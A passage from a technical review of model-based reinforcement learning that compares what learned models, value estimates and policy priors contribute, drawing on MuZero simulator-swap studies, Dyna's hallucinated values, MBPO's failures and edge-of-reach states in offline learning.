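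With the simulator, the median gain over the usual score was about 2 points at 25, 125 and 625 simulations. The benefit of true dynamics therefore depends on the search budget. At 625 simulations the two models were roughly 7 points apart, although subtracting medians gives only an approximate gap. With the simulator, scores rose with more simulations in every task except Hero. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but in that game the simulator leaked information about the ghosts.

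A small gain from a perfect model doesn't prove that the learned model was accurate. He et al. suggest that planning may add little at test time because the policy is already nearly optimal. This fits the Sokoban results, where the trained agents solved 96 percent of the puzzles, so even flawless planning could add only 4 percentage points. To find out which parts are weak, the experimenter has to change the search or the environment so that the agent faces conditions it doesn't already handle well.

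### Search without the policy prior

Hamrick and colleagues first replaced MCTS with *breadth-first search*, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. When this search runs in the simulator, the transitions and rewards are true, and the value estimate is the only learned part it uses.

Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, whether the agent used the simulator or the learned model. The result is easiest to interpret in Sokoban, where the agent has five actions. After five steps of search, it has tried each action once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This agent did much worse than one that followed the policy prior.

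The value network's estimates must have been wrong for some of the states the agent compared. Learning the values of an imperfect policy can't explain the failure. If the estimates had been exact for MuZero's own policy, the *policy improvement theorem* implies that trying each action in the simulator and picking the one with the highest reward plus discounted value would have done at least as well as that policy, but the agent did far worse.

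The value estimates need not have been very wrong to mislead the agent. MuZero's discount factor in Sokoban was 0.99. If the only reward came from solving the puzzle, a step in the wrong direction and back would delay it by two steps and reduce its value by about 2 percent. The agent would therefore take the wrong step if it overestimated that step's value by more than about 2 percent relative to the right step's. Some mistakes are permanent, because a box pushed into a corner can't be pulled out. A well-trained agent rarely makes such pushes, so its value network has probably seen few of the positions that follow.

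Hamrick and colleagues explain the collapse similarly. Value errors are likely to be larger for actions the policy seldom takes, and breadth-first search expands those actions anyway. They expect the same problem, when rewards are sparse, for any planner that relies on the value estimate without the policy prior.

### How the prior hides value errors

MCTS uses the same value network as breadth-first search but doesn't collapse, because it seldom asks for the value of an unlikely action. MuZero rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, and an action that the search hasn't tried starts with a return of 0. Its score then consists only of the bonus c · P · √N, where P is its prior probability and N is the number of simulations so far. With the constants that Schrittwieser and colleagues chose, c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with N. For an action with a prior of 0.01, this gives:

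| Simulations so far | Score of the untried action |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 |
| 625 | 0.32 |
| 3,125 | 0.78 |

Suppose the policy's most likely action has a return of 0.7 on this scale. The search won't try the unlikely action in 625 simulations. It first does so somewhere between 2,500 and 3,000. Until then, the value network's estimate for the state that action leads to has no effect on the agent's move. Once the search has tried the action, an estimate that is too high makes the search keep returning to it and explore the states that follow, which are also unfamiliar.

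Besides the prior, MCTS has other protections against value errors. MuZero averages the returns it finds below each action and usually plays the action it has visited most. The breadth-first search kept the highest value it found and played the action with the highest estimate, so a single overestimated state could decide the move, and a larger tree is more likely to contain one. The collapse therefore shows that the value network made serious errors, but not how much of the difference between the two searches is due to the prior. An ordinary MCTS with the simulator, the learned value network and a uniform prior would separate the prior's effect from that of the other protections, but Hamrick and colleagues don't report such a test.

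### New mazes

Changing the environment gives a more realistic test, because MuZero can keep its normal search. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, which a program generated by carving corridors and removing some of the walls at random. They tested the agents on new mazes from the same program and on a hand-built maze modeled on Ms. Pacman. The agents could see the walls, so the rules stayed the same. The hand-built maze also had fewer ghosts at the start, always one, while the generated mazes had two on average.

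| | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of search | Very slight | Somewhat larger, above all after training on few mazes |
| Simulations at which the score begins to fall | 125 | 3,125 |
| Correlation of budget and score, generated mazes | −0.54 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of budget and score, hand-built maze | −0.54 | 0.33 |

The simulator helped most when the agent had trained on only a few mazes, so search with a correct model can make up for some missing experience. But the scores leveled off far below those of agents trained directly on the type of maze used in the test. Since the transitions and rewards were now correct, the possible causes are the value estimate, the policy prior and the search itself. Too little search can't be the whole explanation, because increasing the budget to 3,125 simulations made the agents worse. This decline fits the calculation above, in which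 a large budget eventually forces the search to try actions that the prior had ruled out.

Over the ranges tested, varied experience also mattered more than search. In the runs with the simulator, the number of training mazes explained about three times as much of the variation in scores as the search budget did.

A larger search budget takes the agent further from familiar action sequences, so one can treat the budget as a measure of distance. On this measure, the learned model begins to reduce the score long before the value estimate and policy prior do in the simulator. This order is uncertain because the runs with the learned model also used the learned values, and a flawed transition model may produce hidden states for which the value network's estimates are especially poor. The value estimate and policy prior also seem to account for more of the lost return, since true dynamics and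 rewards improved the scores only somewhat and left a large gap to direct training.

### A learned model that was good enough

Using a learned model doesn't seem to have hurt MuZero in Go, where it matched AlphaZero even in much longer searches than those used in training. Each system trained its own value estimate and policy prior using its own model, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of knowing the rules during training and play, not the effect of swapping models within one agent.

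Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaZero used a simulator of the game's rules, which supplied the next position, the list of legal moves and the true result when a game ended. MuZero was given the legal moves only for the actual position on the board. Deeper in its search it could try illegal moves or play on after the game had ended, so it had to learn to avoid illegal moves and to keep predicting the same result after the end of the game.

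Matching AlphaZero's strength doesn't prove that MuZero's model reproduces the rules. MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero in Go with a smaller network for each position, 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of the dynamics function may deepen MuZero's analysis of the position. If so, the dynamics function helps evaluate positions, and a more accurate value estimate could make up for errors in the imagined positions. The comparison is also weak evidence about the quality of the values, because both systems could misjudge the same positions and still be equally strong.

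### Why two studies of MuZero blame different parts

He et al. concluded that errors in MuZero's model limit how much planning can improve its policy. Their searches improved much more with the true model than with the learned one, whereas the median gain in the simulator swap was about 2 points. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies left different learned parts in place.

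| Search | Learned parts it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: MCTS, learned model, uniform prior | Transition model, reward predictor | Failed completely in two of three environments |
| He and colleagues: MCTS, true model, uniform prior | None | Far better than the learned model in Cart Pole |
| Hamrick and colleagues: breadth-first search, simulator | Value estimate | Collapsed |
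| Hamrick and colleagues: MCTS, simulator | Value estimate, policy prior | About 2 points above the usual score |

He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts, so its errors could not affect their results. In the breadth-first search with the simulator, only the value network could be at fault. The results are compatible because each study exposed errors in the part it kept. MuZero's model and value estimate are both unreliable for actions its policy seldom takes, and errors in either are enough to ruin a search that has no policy prior to guide it.

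Both tests demand more of the part they test than MuZero's normal search would. The random rollouts consisted largely of unlikely action sequences, for which the model is least accurate. They could also extend a plan to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, well beyond the number of steps used in training. In normal use, MuZero ends each simulation early with a value estimate, so it depends less on long predictions. It also never has to choose its moves by taking the highest value among all possible actions. The prior keeps its search mostly where both parts are fairly accurate.

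The two studies can't show whether the model or the value estimate fails first as inputs move away from the training data. They share no environment, and neither study replaced the model and the value estimate separately in the same agent. They also don't separate transition errors from reward errors.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude more generally that even a perfect model can't make an agent perform well in new situations if its value estimate and policy don't generalize. They add that if both do generalize, it is unclear why the agent needs a model there. The maze results suggest a partial answer, because the simulator helped most when agents had learned their values and policy from only a few mazes. A good model can help an agent whose value estimate and policy are mediocre, as long as they are good enough to guide the search.

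### Other ways of using a model

Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to predict observations in five of the tasks, to see whether the lack of an observation target had affected their findings. The agents usually started learning sooner, and their models were slightly more accurate, but search contributed about as much to the final scores as before. The exception was Acrobot, where an agent that used search only to compute its training targets earned no reward unless it also learned to predict observations. The researchers didn't repeat the simulator swap with these agents, so we don't know whether the agents' value estimates had the same weaknesses. In a separate study, He and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to MuZero's original training method, and suspect that richer training signals would help a model generalize when data are scarce.

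An agent can also use its model to improve training rather than to plan each move. In *value expansion*, the model predicts a rollout of H steps under the current policy, and the agent adds up the predicted rewards and a discounted value estimate for the last state. The agent can use this sum as the target for its value estimate (critic expansion) or as the quantity its policy learns to maximize (actor expansion). A better model should allow longer rollouts and more accurate sums.

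*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving agents the simulator throughout training. The experiments covered five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to running, with rollout lengths (H) from 0 to 30 steps. Agents with the simulator learned at almost the same rate as agents with a learned model. In both cases, longer rollouts stopped helping at about five steps, so accumulating model error can't explain why they stopped helping.

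*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), an extended study, combined the results across tasks and found a clearer difference. The simulator raised final performance by up to about 20 percent over the learned model with critic expansion, but did not improve it with actor expansion. The study also added four simplified Atari games, in which critic expansion did not help even with the simulator.

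Part of the reason is that the value estimates were already good. When Palenicek and colleagues compared the targets for different values of H, the averages were almost the same, so a perfect model had little to correct. Longer rollouts made the targets much noisier, but this didn't explain the result, because the same pattern appeared in agents with a deterministic policy, whose targets don't become noisier in a deterministic simulator, and in agents that averaged each target over many rollouts. Changing the discount factor also made no difference.

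Actor expansion had another problem. It improves the policy by calculating how a small change in the agent's actions would affect the whole rollout, and these calculated effects can become enormous over many steps. On the running task Halfcheetah, this happened from H = 3 with the simulator but only from H = 20 with the learned model. The true dynamics were therefore harder to learn from, possibly because contact with the ground makes them change abruptly.

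Palenicek and colleagues also tested Retrace, which builds multi-step targets from stored real experience without a model. It performed about as well as critic expansion with a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster. This is a strong argument against building more accurate models for value expansion on tasks like these.

However, the experiments don't test agents in unfamiliar situations. Their rollouts started from states the agents had visited, and the scores came from the training environment, so the finding that the values were nearly correct applies only under those conditions. If a rollout ends in a state whose value estimate is wrong, the error enters the target even with true dynamics, and discounting over a few steps hardly reduces it.

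The results don't extend to Dyna-style agents either. Palenicek and colleagues left them out because they considered it obvious that such agents benefit from a perfect model.

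## How does training on imagined states corrupt value estimates?

In tests, even a perfect model has helped Dyna-style agents less than one might expect. An imperfect model can also do lasting harm, because the training target for each imagined step includes the value of the resulting state, and that state may not exist.

### One planning update

Dyna-Q, the original algorithm, learns *action values*. Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of its return if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy afterward. After a real step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates

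Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent also uses this step to train its model. It then makes one or more planning updates:

1. The agent draws a real state s from its memory and picks an action a.
2. The model predicts a reward r̂ and a next state ŝ′.
3. The agent moves Q(s,a) toward r̂ + γ max Q(ŝ′,a′).

In step 3, the target for a real state's value includes the value of a simulated state. This is harmless in the simple Dyna that Murphy describes, because the model is a table of recorded outcomes, so ŝ′ is always a state the agent has seen. A neural network model can predict a state that no sequence of real actions reaches. The agent never trains the value of such a state on real experience, so the value depends on the value network's initial weights and how it generalizes.

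*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) calls these values hallucinated. Its *Hallucinated Value Hypothesis* is that moving the values of real states toward the values of simulated states makes it harder to learn a good policy. The paper also applies the term to the values of real states that the agent rarely visits, because those are barely trained too.

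### How one impossible state reverses a choice

An agent in state A can step right or left. Stepping right leads to B, and a second step right leads to the exit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the agent steps left, it hits a wall and stays in A. With γ = 0.9, the correct action values in A are 0.9 for right and 0.81 for left, because hitting the wall wastes one step.

Suppose the agent has learned these values, but its model predicts that a step left from A leads to W, a position inside the wall. The predicted reward for the step is 0, which is correct. The value network has never trained on W and happens to give it a value of 1.5. With η = 1, one planning update sets Q(A, left) to 0 + 0.9 · 1.5 = 1.35. Left now looks better than right, so the agent walks into the wall.

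Each real bump lowers the value, first to 0.9 · 1.35 = 1.215 and then to 1.09, 0.98 and 0.89, at which point the agent would turn right. But Dyna also makes planning updates between real steps, and any update that draws A and "left" raises the value to 1.35 again.

Correcting either the model or the value network would solve the problem. The target would be 0.81 if the model predicted A instead of W, or if the network gave W a value of 0.9, the value of the state the agent would really be in. However, W has no true value of its own, just as Talvitie's malformed explosions had no true reward. An experimenter can replace the learned transition model with the true one here, but has to choose a convention for W's value before replacing the value estimate.

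The bumps also give the model the data it needs to stop predicting W. But a hallucinated value that is too low can go uncorrected, like an underestimated reward, because the agent avoids the step that would expose the model's mistake.

### Four kinds of planning update

Aminmansour and colleagues compare four variants of Dyna. The model can predict forward, from a state to its successor, or backward, from a state to a possible predecessor. The update can be one-step, using one reward and the value of the neighboring state, or multi-step, adding up the rewards along the imagined path before using a value.

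| Variant | State whose value changes | State whose value enters the target |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | The latest state on the path, real or simulated | Its simulated successor |
| Forward, multi-step | The real state at the start of the path | The simulated state at its end |
| Backward, one-step | A simulated predecessor | The state after it, which is simulated from the second step back |
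| Backward, multi-step | A simulated predecessor | The real state at the end of the path |

Suppose a backward model starts from a real state s and predicts its predecessor ŝ₁, then that state's predecessor ŝ₂. The one-step target for ŝ₂ is r̂₂ + γ max Q(ŝ₁,a), which depends on the value of the simulated state ŝ₁. This can corrupt the values of real states too, because ŝ₂ may exist in the real environment even when ŝ₁ does not. The multi-step target is r̂₂ + γr̂₁ + γ² max Q(s,a), which uses only the value of the real state s. The number of rewards in the target has to grow with the length of the path, because with a fixed number, the target for a long enough path would again use the value of a simulated state.

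A backward update is also safe if the agent takes only one step back. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had already suggested that such updates should do less harm, because a poor model then changes the value of a fictional state instead of a real one. In a small grid with four rooms, their backward planner learned faster than their forward planner, but later in training it did slightly worse than replaying stored experience.

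One disadvantage of backward models is that their target changes as the policy changes, because the most likely predecessor of a state depends on how the policy usually reaches it. Multi-step updates also sum more predicted rewards than one-step updates, so they depend more on the reward predictor.

### BorderWorld and three benchmarks

Aminmansour and colleagues designed BorderWorld to make hallucinated values likely. The agent moves around a 42 × 42 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the center. A border of unreachable cells surrounds the area where it can move. The researchers gave each agent a model that was perfect except that it predicted moves into the border. They also set all initial values to 1, so the border cells' starting values were too high. Each agent ran for 250,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 30 runs.

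The three variants that can bootstrap from simulated states improved slightly and then plateaued. After 100,000 steps, their value estimates were high in real cells next to the border, although only the goal gives any reward. The agents moved toward the border instead of the goal. The multi-step backward agent and the backward agent that took only one step back did not have these inflated values and collected much more reward. With one-step updates, the values of the border cells themselves had begun to fall, so the problem might eventually disappear, but it had already lasted for most of the experiment.

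BorderWorld shows that hallucinated values can ruin learning, but not how often they do, because the researchers built in both the model's error and the high initial values. They therefore also ran experiments on three standard tasks: balancing a pole (Cartpole), navigating to a goal (Puddleworld) and catching falling objects (Catcher). They trained neural network models on 100,000 recorded steps per task and started the value estimates from random weights.

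With these fixed models, the multi-step backward agent did best overall. In Catcher and Puddleworld, planning caused the other three variants to do worse than Q-learning, which makes the same updates on real experience without planning. In Cartpole, only the multi-step forward agent did worse than Q-learning.

The one-step backward agent complicates this explanation. It never bootstraps from a simulated state, yet it also did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld. Aminmansour and colleagues think it spread information about rewards too slowly. Some of the multi-step agent's advantage may therefore come from spreading that information quickly rather than avoiding hallucinated values.

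When the models continued to learn every 32 steps, the multi-step backward agent kept its advantage in Catcher and Puddleworld. The variants performed more similarly in Cartpole, where the one-step forward agent did well only when it didn't extend its imagined paths. The researchers acknowledge that a state can have several predecessors, which makes backward prediction uncertain even in a deterministic environment. They avoided the problem of a changing policy by collecting the initial training data with a fixed policy, and say that agents need better ways to update forward and backward models during learning.

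### Why a better model was not enough

*The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (Holland, Talvitie and Bowling, 2018) tested a Dyna agent that had a perfect model of each of six Atari games. After each real step, the agent imagined one step from each of 100 remembered states. A comparison agent made just as many training updates but used only its stored real experience. In every game except Seaquest, the agent with the perfect model did little better.

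Hallucinated states can't explain this result, because a perfect model doesn't produce any. Holland and colleagues instead argue that a single step from a remembered state adds little to what the agent has already stored. The agent did much better when it imagined 10 paths of 10 steps, or one path of 100 steps, than when it imagined 100 single steps. With a learned model, paths of medium length usually worked best because errors accumulated on longer ones. In Space Invaders, the learned model failed to predict bullets, and planning with it worked especially badly.

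In this study, even a model learned during play gave an advantage over extra updates on real data in three of the six games. This result is more favorable to Dyna than Aminmansour and colleagues suggest when they cite the study as evidence that more accurate models are unlikely to fix Dyna's failures.

van Hasselt and colleagues make a related argument about stored experience. If a model perfectly reproduces the recorded transitions and the agent uses it only for recorded states and actions, planning is the same as replaying those transitions. An imperfect model used in this way should therefore do no better than replay. In Atari games, they found that a replay-based agent outperformed an earlier model-based agent while using less experience and computation.

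They also show that planning updates can make values grow without limit. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and it assigns a value of w to a real state and 2w to a simulated state that follows it. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, each update of the real state changes w by

0.1 · (0.9 · 2w − w) = 0.08w

The weight grows by 8 percent per update, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times as large. If the agent also trained the simulated state toward its true value of 0, each of these additional updates would reduce w by 40 percent, so w would shrink overall. The values diverge because the agent uses the simulated state's value as a target but never trains it. A small initial error can therefore become very large even if the reward predictor is exact.

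Van Hasselt and colleagues recommend using forward models to choose actions rather than to train values. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it and collects data that correct the model. In the four-room grid, searching deeper before each action helped their agent learn faster, although its model was a table learned in a deterministic environment.

### When imagined steps improve the values

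An agent without a model also bootstraps from value estimates it hasn't trained. Suppose its memory contains a step from x to x′. The target for that step uses the estimated value of the action the current policy would take in x′, even if the agent has never tried that action there. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) tested how well value estimates handle such actions.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model-free agent to make a simulated dog walk and set aside 5 percent of its experience for testing. They then returned the simulator to the states in this test set, took the action the current policy preferred, and recorded the actual outcome. The value network's error was lowest on the training data, higher on the original test steps, and highest on the new steps. Since the new steps all started from states the agent had visited, the additional error came from unfamiliar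 actions. Like the Bellman residual, this error doesn't measure how far the value estimate is from the true return.

MAD-TD replaces 5 percent of each training batch with imagined steps. Each starts from a real state, takes the current policy's action, and uses the model's predicted reward and next state. With this data, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar actions closed and the early overestimation disappeared. On the dog tasks, making more training updates per real step stalled or reduced performance without imagined data, but improved it or left it about the same with imagined data.

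MAD-TD is a one-step forward method, so it moves the values of real states toward the values of simulated ones. Under a strict reading of the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, this should make learning worse. MAD-TD's success shows that such updates are risky but not always harmful.

Voelcker and colleagues also tested which features of the imagined data mattered. Choosing the imagined actions at random removed the benefit, so adding more data was not enough by itself. Performance fell steadily as they made the model smaller. A model with 64 units per hidden layer still helped somewhat, but much smaller ones made the agent perform worse than it did without imagined data.

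One paper argues that a model may generalize better than a value estimate because training pushes the policy toward actions with high estimated values, including those the value network overestimates. The model's errors don't depend directly on this search for high values. To test the first part of the argument, the researchers looked for small changes to an action that would greatly change its estimated value. On simulated humanoid tasks, such changes had larger effects when the value network had trained without imagined data.

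The experiment is evidence that a value estimate can fail at unfamiliar actions while the model is still accurate enough to correct it. But the researchers didn't compare the errors of the model and the value estimate at increasing distances from the training data. The model's advantage may also disappear if a policy trains in the model enough to exploit its mistakes, as in *World Models*. MAD-TD reduces this risk by using few imagined steps, each starting from a visited state. Voelcker and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a good model and may work less well if the current policy goes to states that older policies didn't visit. In some simple environments, MAD-TD did worse than a strong agent without a model.

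### Why one benchmark hid a failure

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested MBPO, the short-rollout algorithm of Janner and colleagues, on two collections of simulated control tasks that use the same physics engine. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, MBPO matched or outperformed SAC, the model-free algorithm it is based on. On six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO never did better than a random policy, although SAC learned them. ALM, a Dyna-style algorithm with a different design, failed on the same six tasks.

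To test whether model errors caused the failure, they replaced the learned model with the simulator. MBPO could then learn tasks on which it had failed completely, and it underestimated value much less severely. But in four of the six tasks they tested, it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. Model errors therefore explained only part of the failure, since MBPO also had trouble learning its value estimates and policy from correct imagined steps. One possible reason is that MBPO makes 20 training updates per real step, while SAC makes one.

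Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, found a simple cause for much of the gap between the two collections, which the 2024 paper had described as fundamental. MBPO trains one network to predict both the change in state and the reward. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the two targets had very different scales, so training gave the reward little weight. The network predicted rewards near zero even for familiar steps that had earned much more.

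Imagined steps made up most of the data for the value estimate, so it learned to assign low values to almost everything. When the researchers put the targets on a common scale, the reward errors nearly disappeared, the values rose and the policy improved. The errors in the value estimate came from the reward predictor. Because the reward predictor failed on its own training data, this result doesn't show which part generalizes worst.

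A second change had the network predict the next state directly instead of the change in state, which made its predictions less uncertain. With both changes, MBPO kept its strong results in Gym and outperformed SAC on five of seven control tasks where it had previously failed, all except the two with a hopping robot. Two related algorithms that filter or penalize uncertain imagined steps had the same problem until they were given the same changes. Filtering by uncertainty isn't a reliable solution because a model can be confident in an incorrect reward prediction.

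### What makes imagined data harmful

The accuracy of the predicted rewards and states seems to matter more than the amount of imagined data. MAD-TD used 5 percent imagined data and MBPO used up to 95 percent, but even a small amount severely hurt MBPO on the standing task, and the later repair worked by changing the model's training targets. A small share of imagined data still limits the damage when the predictions are wrong.

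It also matters whether the agent can correct values at simulated states. Nothing in BorderWorld connected the value of a border cell to the value of the real cell where the agent would end up. MAD-TD trains its model so that the value of a predicted state matches the value of the real next state. This directly counters hallucinated values, at least for steps like those in the data, and may explain part of MAD-TD's success. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) instead trains a separate network to estimate whether a predicted state is reachable. Its Dyna agent ignores an update if the estimated probability of reaching the predicted state in one step is below 5 percent.

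Avoiding every unfamiliar state would also remove most of the benefit of planning. Imagined steps helped Holland and colleagues' agent when they went beyond its stored experience, and helped MAD-TD when they covered actions that the policy preferred but had not tried. The model and the value estimate are also least reliable on those steps. An agent can discover some of the resulting mistakes if it keeps acting in the real environment, which an agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't do. An agent with a fixed dataset may also bootstrap from edge-of-reach states, whose values it never trains even if its model is perfect.

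## Why can offline agents collapse when their model becomes perfect?

Offline learning uses only a fixed set of recordings, which makes it useful in areas such as medicine and robotics, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. But an offline agent can't discover its mistakes by acting on them. Sims and colleagues showed how serious this can be. When they replaced a leading offline agent's learned model with the true dynamics, the agent lost more than 80 percent of its score on five of nine benchmark datasets.

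### Short rollouts and a penalty for uncertainty

Without a model, an offline agent bootstraps from the values of actions that nobody recorded, and no later experience corrects them. Model-based methods let the agent try such actions in a learned model instead. Most of them follow the same procedure, which is the short-rollout algorithm of Janner and colleagues applied to a fixed dataset:

1. Train several models on the dataset, each of which predicts the next state and the reward.
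2. Start from recorded states and run the current policy in the models for k steps, typically between 1 and 5.
3. Train the value estimate and the policy on a mixture of imagined and recorded steps, then return to step 2.

This procedure fails without further protection. Researchers had blamed model errors, so they lowered the reward wherever the models seemed unreliable. The agent learns from r̂(s,a) − λU(s,a), where U measures uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOPO computes U from the spread that the models predict, and MOBILE computes it from how much the value targets differ between models.

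If model errors were the only problem, an agent with a perfect model would need no penalty. Sims and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. An expert policy scores roughly 100 on it. The table compares MOBILE, the leading method at the time, with their method, RAVL. "Mixed" datasets contain the experience of an agent that was still learning.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
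|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
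| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average falls from 96.7 to 38.5, while RAVL's rises slightly, from 93.8 to 96.0. The second column also applies to MOPO and similar methods, because they differ only in their penalties, and with the true dynamics there is no uncertainty to penalize.

### A state that supplies targets but never learns

A simple example shows how a perfect model can lead to this result. An agent in a row of cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on can stay or step right. Staying in cell 0 earns 0.1 per step, and nothing else earns a reward. With γ = 0.9, staying in cell 0 forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and every other cell is worth 0. The dataset contains only cell 0, and rollouts last two steps.

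The rollouts can produce four kinds of step: from 0 to 0, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 1 and from 1 to 2. Cell 2 appears only as the place where a rollout ends. The agent never acts from there, so it never updates the cell's value. Suppose this value happens to be 2. The updates then give

Q(1, right) = 0.9 · 2 = 1.8

Q(0, right) = 0.9 · 1.8 = 1.62

Stepping right from cell 0 now looks better than staying there, which is worth 1. The agent gives up its only source of reward and walks to cell 2, where it gets no reward. Collecting more rollouts doesn't help, because each one stops when it reaches cell 2.

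If the untrained value were −2 instead, an agent in cell 1 would prefer to stay there, which is worth 0, and the wrong value would never reach cell 0. Choosing the best action thus passes on overestimates and filters out underestimates.

Sims and colleagues call cell 2 an *edge-of-reach* state, meaning that some policy can reach it at step k, the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach it earlier. They prove that an error of ε in the value of the last state contributes an error of γ^{k−t}ε to the value at step t. When k = 1, every state outside the dataset that a rollout reaches is edge-of-reach, and the error is multiplied only by γ when it propagates to the starting state.

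In a neural network, the error can also grow, as it does in van Hasselt and colleagues' example, because raising the values of cells 0 and 1 changes weights that are also used to compute the value of cell 2.

### Evidence that the values were at fault

With a learned model and no penalty, value estimates on Walker2d medium-expert exceeded 10^10. The agent's imagined rewards stayed below 10 per step, so with the discount factor of 0.99 that Sims and colleagues used, the correct values could not have exceeded 1,000. The imagined rewards were also realistic, averaging 3.96 per step in both the model and the simulator on this dataset, and 4.89 against 5.01 on HalfCheetah medium.

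These figures show that the agent had not found a place where the model wrongly predicted huge rewards. The model could still be at fault in another way, because a transition to an impossible state can lead to a hallucinated value even when the rewards look normal. But the agent also collapsed when the model was swapped for a simulator, which produces no impossible states, so they can't explain that collapse.

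Sims and colleagues then built a small environment where they could correct the values directly. The agent moves around a plane, and each action adds to its position. Episodes start in a square and should last 30 steps, but they cut the rollouts off after 10. Although the dynamics were exact, values grew without limit. The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training, then started aiming for places it had not yet seen. By about round 160 it was reaching edge-of-reach states, from which it got no feedback, and its return collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary state at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

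The agent learned successfully when the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states and changed nothing else, even though this corrected only 0.4 percent of the states it sampled. This is the clearest causal evidence in the study. Such a correction isn't practical on D4RL, so the evidence there comes from the swap, the rewards and the success of a remedy aimed at the values.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

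RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, removes the penalty on uncertain dynamics and trains N value networks instead of the usual two. Each of them learns from the target

r + γ · min Q_i(s′, π(s′)), with the minimum over i = 1, …, N

Taking the minimum changes little at states the agent has trained on, because the networks' estimates are similar there. At edge-of-reach states the estimates vary more, and the lowest is usually well below the average. For 10 independent, normally distributed estimates, the gap would be about 1.54 standard deviations, the opposite of a planner's bias toward overestimated plans. In the row of cells, three networks might value cell 2 at 2, 0.5 and −1. The target uses −1, so the agent stays in cell 0.

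RAVL used 10 networks on every dataset except Hopper medium-expert, which needed 30. An extra training term keeps the networks from becoming too similar. In the small environment, their outputs differed far more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and the agent learned about as well as it did with the corrected values.

EDAC had already used the same technique successfully without a model, but there it also discourages any action that differs much from the recorded ones. RAVL can try those actions in the model, so it mainly discourages unfamiliar states. This may explain why RAVL scores higher than EDAC on HalfCheetah medium (78.7 against 65.9) and HalfCheetah mixed (74.9 against 61.3). However, taking a minimum also undervalues edge-of-reach states that are good.

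### What else the swap changed

Swapping in the perfect model also removed MOBILE's penalty, so the two MOBILE columns in the table don't isolate the effect of accuracy. The agent with a learned model and no penalty also performed poorly on Walker2d medium-expert, so the collapse occurs with either model once the penalty is gone. A better model hurts because it disables a penalty whose size depends on the model's uncertainty, not because accuracy itself is harmful.

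The penalty seems to have protected the value estimates by accident, because uncertainty about the dynamics tends to rise with distance from the dataset, where edge-of-reach states are also more common. But MOPO's penalty correlated only loosely with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks (0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets). The two safeguards are not interchangeable, since Sims and colleagues got better results from RAVL on tasks with image observations when they kept a penalty on uncertain dynamics.

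Some details of the comparison call for caution, though they could not plausibly explain a fall from 115.2 to 7.7. MOBILE's scores with the learned model match previously published ones exactly, so they were probably not rerun, and small differences between the columns could come from the code. The HalfCheetah medium and mixed datasets have the same score and spread under true dynamics, which may be a copying error. RAVL also had an advantage, because the researchers retuned its diversity weight for the true dynamics, from 1 to 200 in one case. The penalized methods had no equivalent setting, because their penalty was zero at any weight.

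The unpenalized runs with a learned model are better evidence than the swap of which part fails first. In those runs, both the model and the value estimate had to generalize a few steps beyond the data. The predicted rewards stayed close to the true ones over that distance, while the values became wrong by many orders of magnitude. In these tasks, then, the value estimate failed before the model did. The order may not hold elsewhere, because Sims and colleagues say that models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate. In a harder environment, both kinds of error could matter from the start.

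### Letting rollouts run longer

If short rollouts create the problem, longer ones should reduce it. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, extend the result on error propagation to a whole rollout of H steps. The error in the first value is at most

Σ γ^j δ_j + γ^H ε, with the sum running from j = 0 to H − 1,

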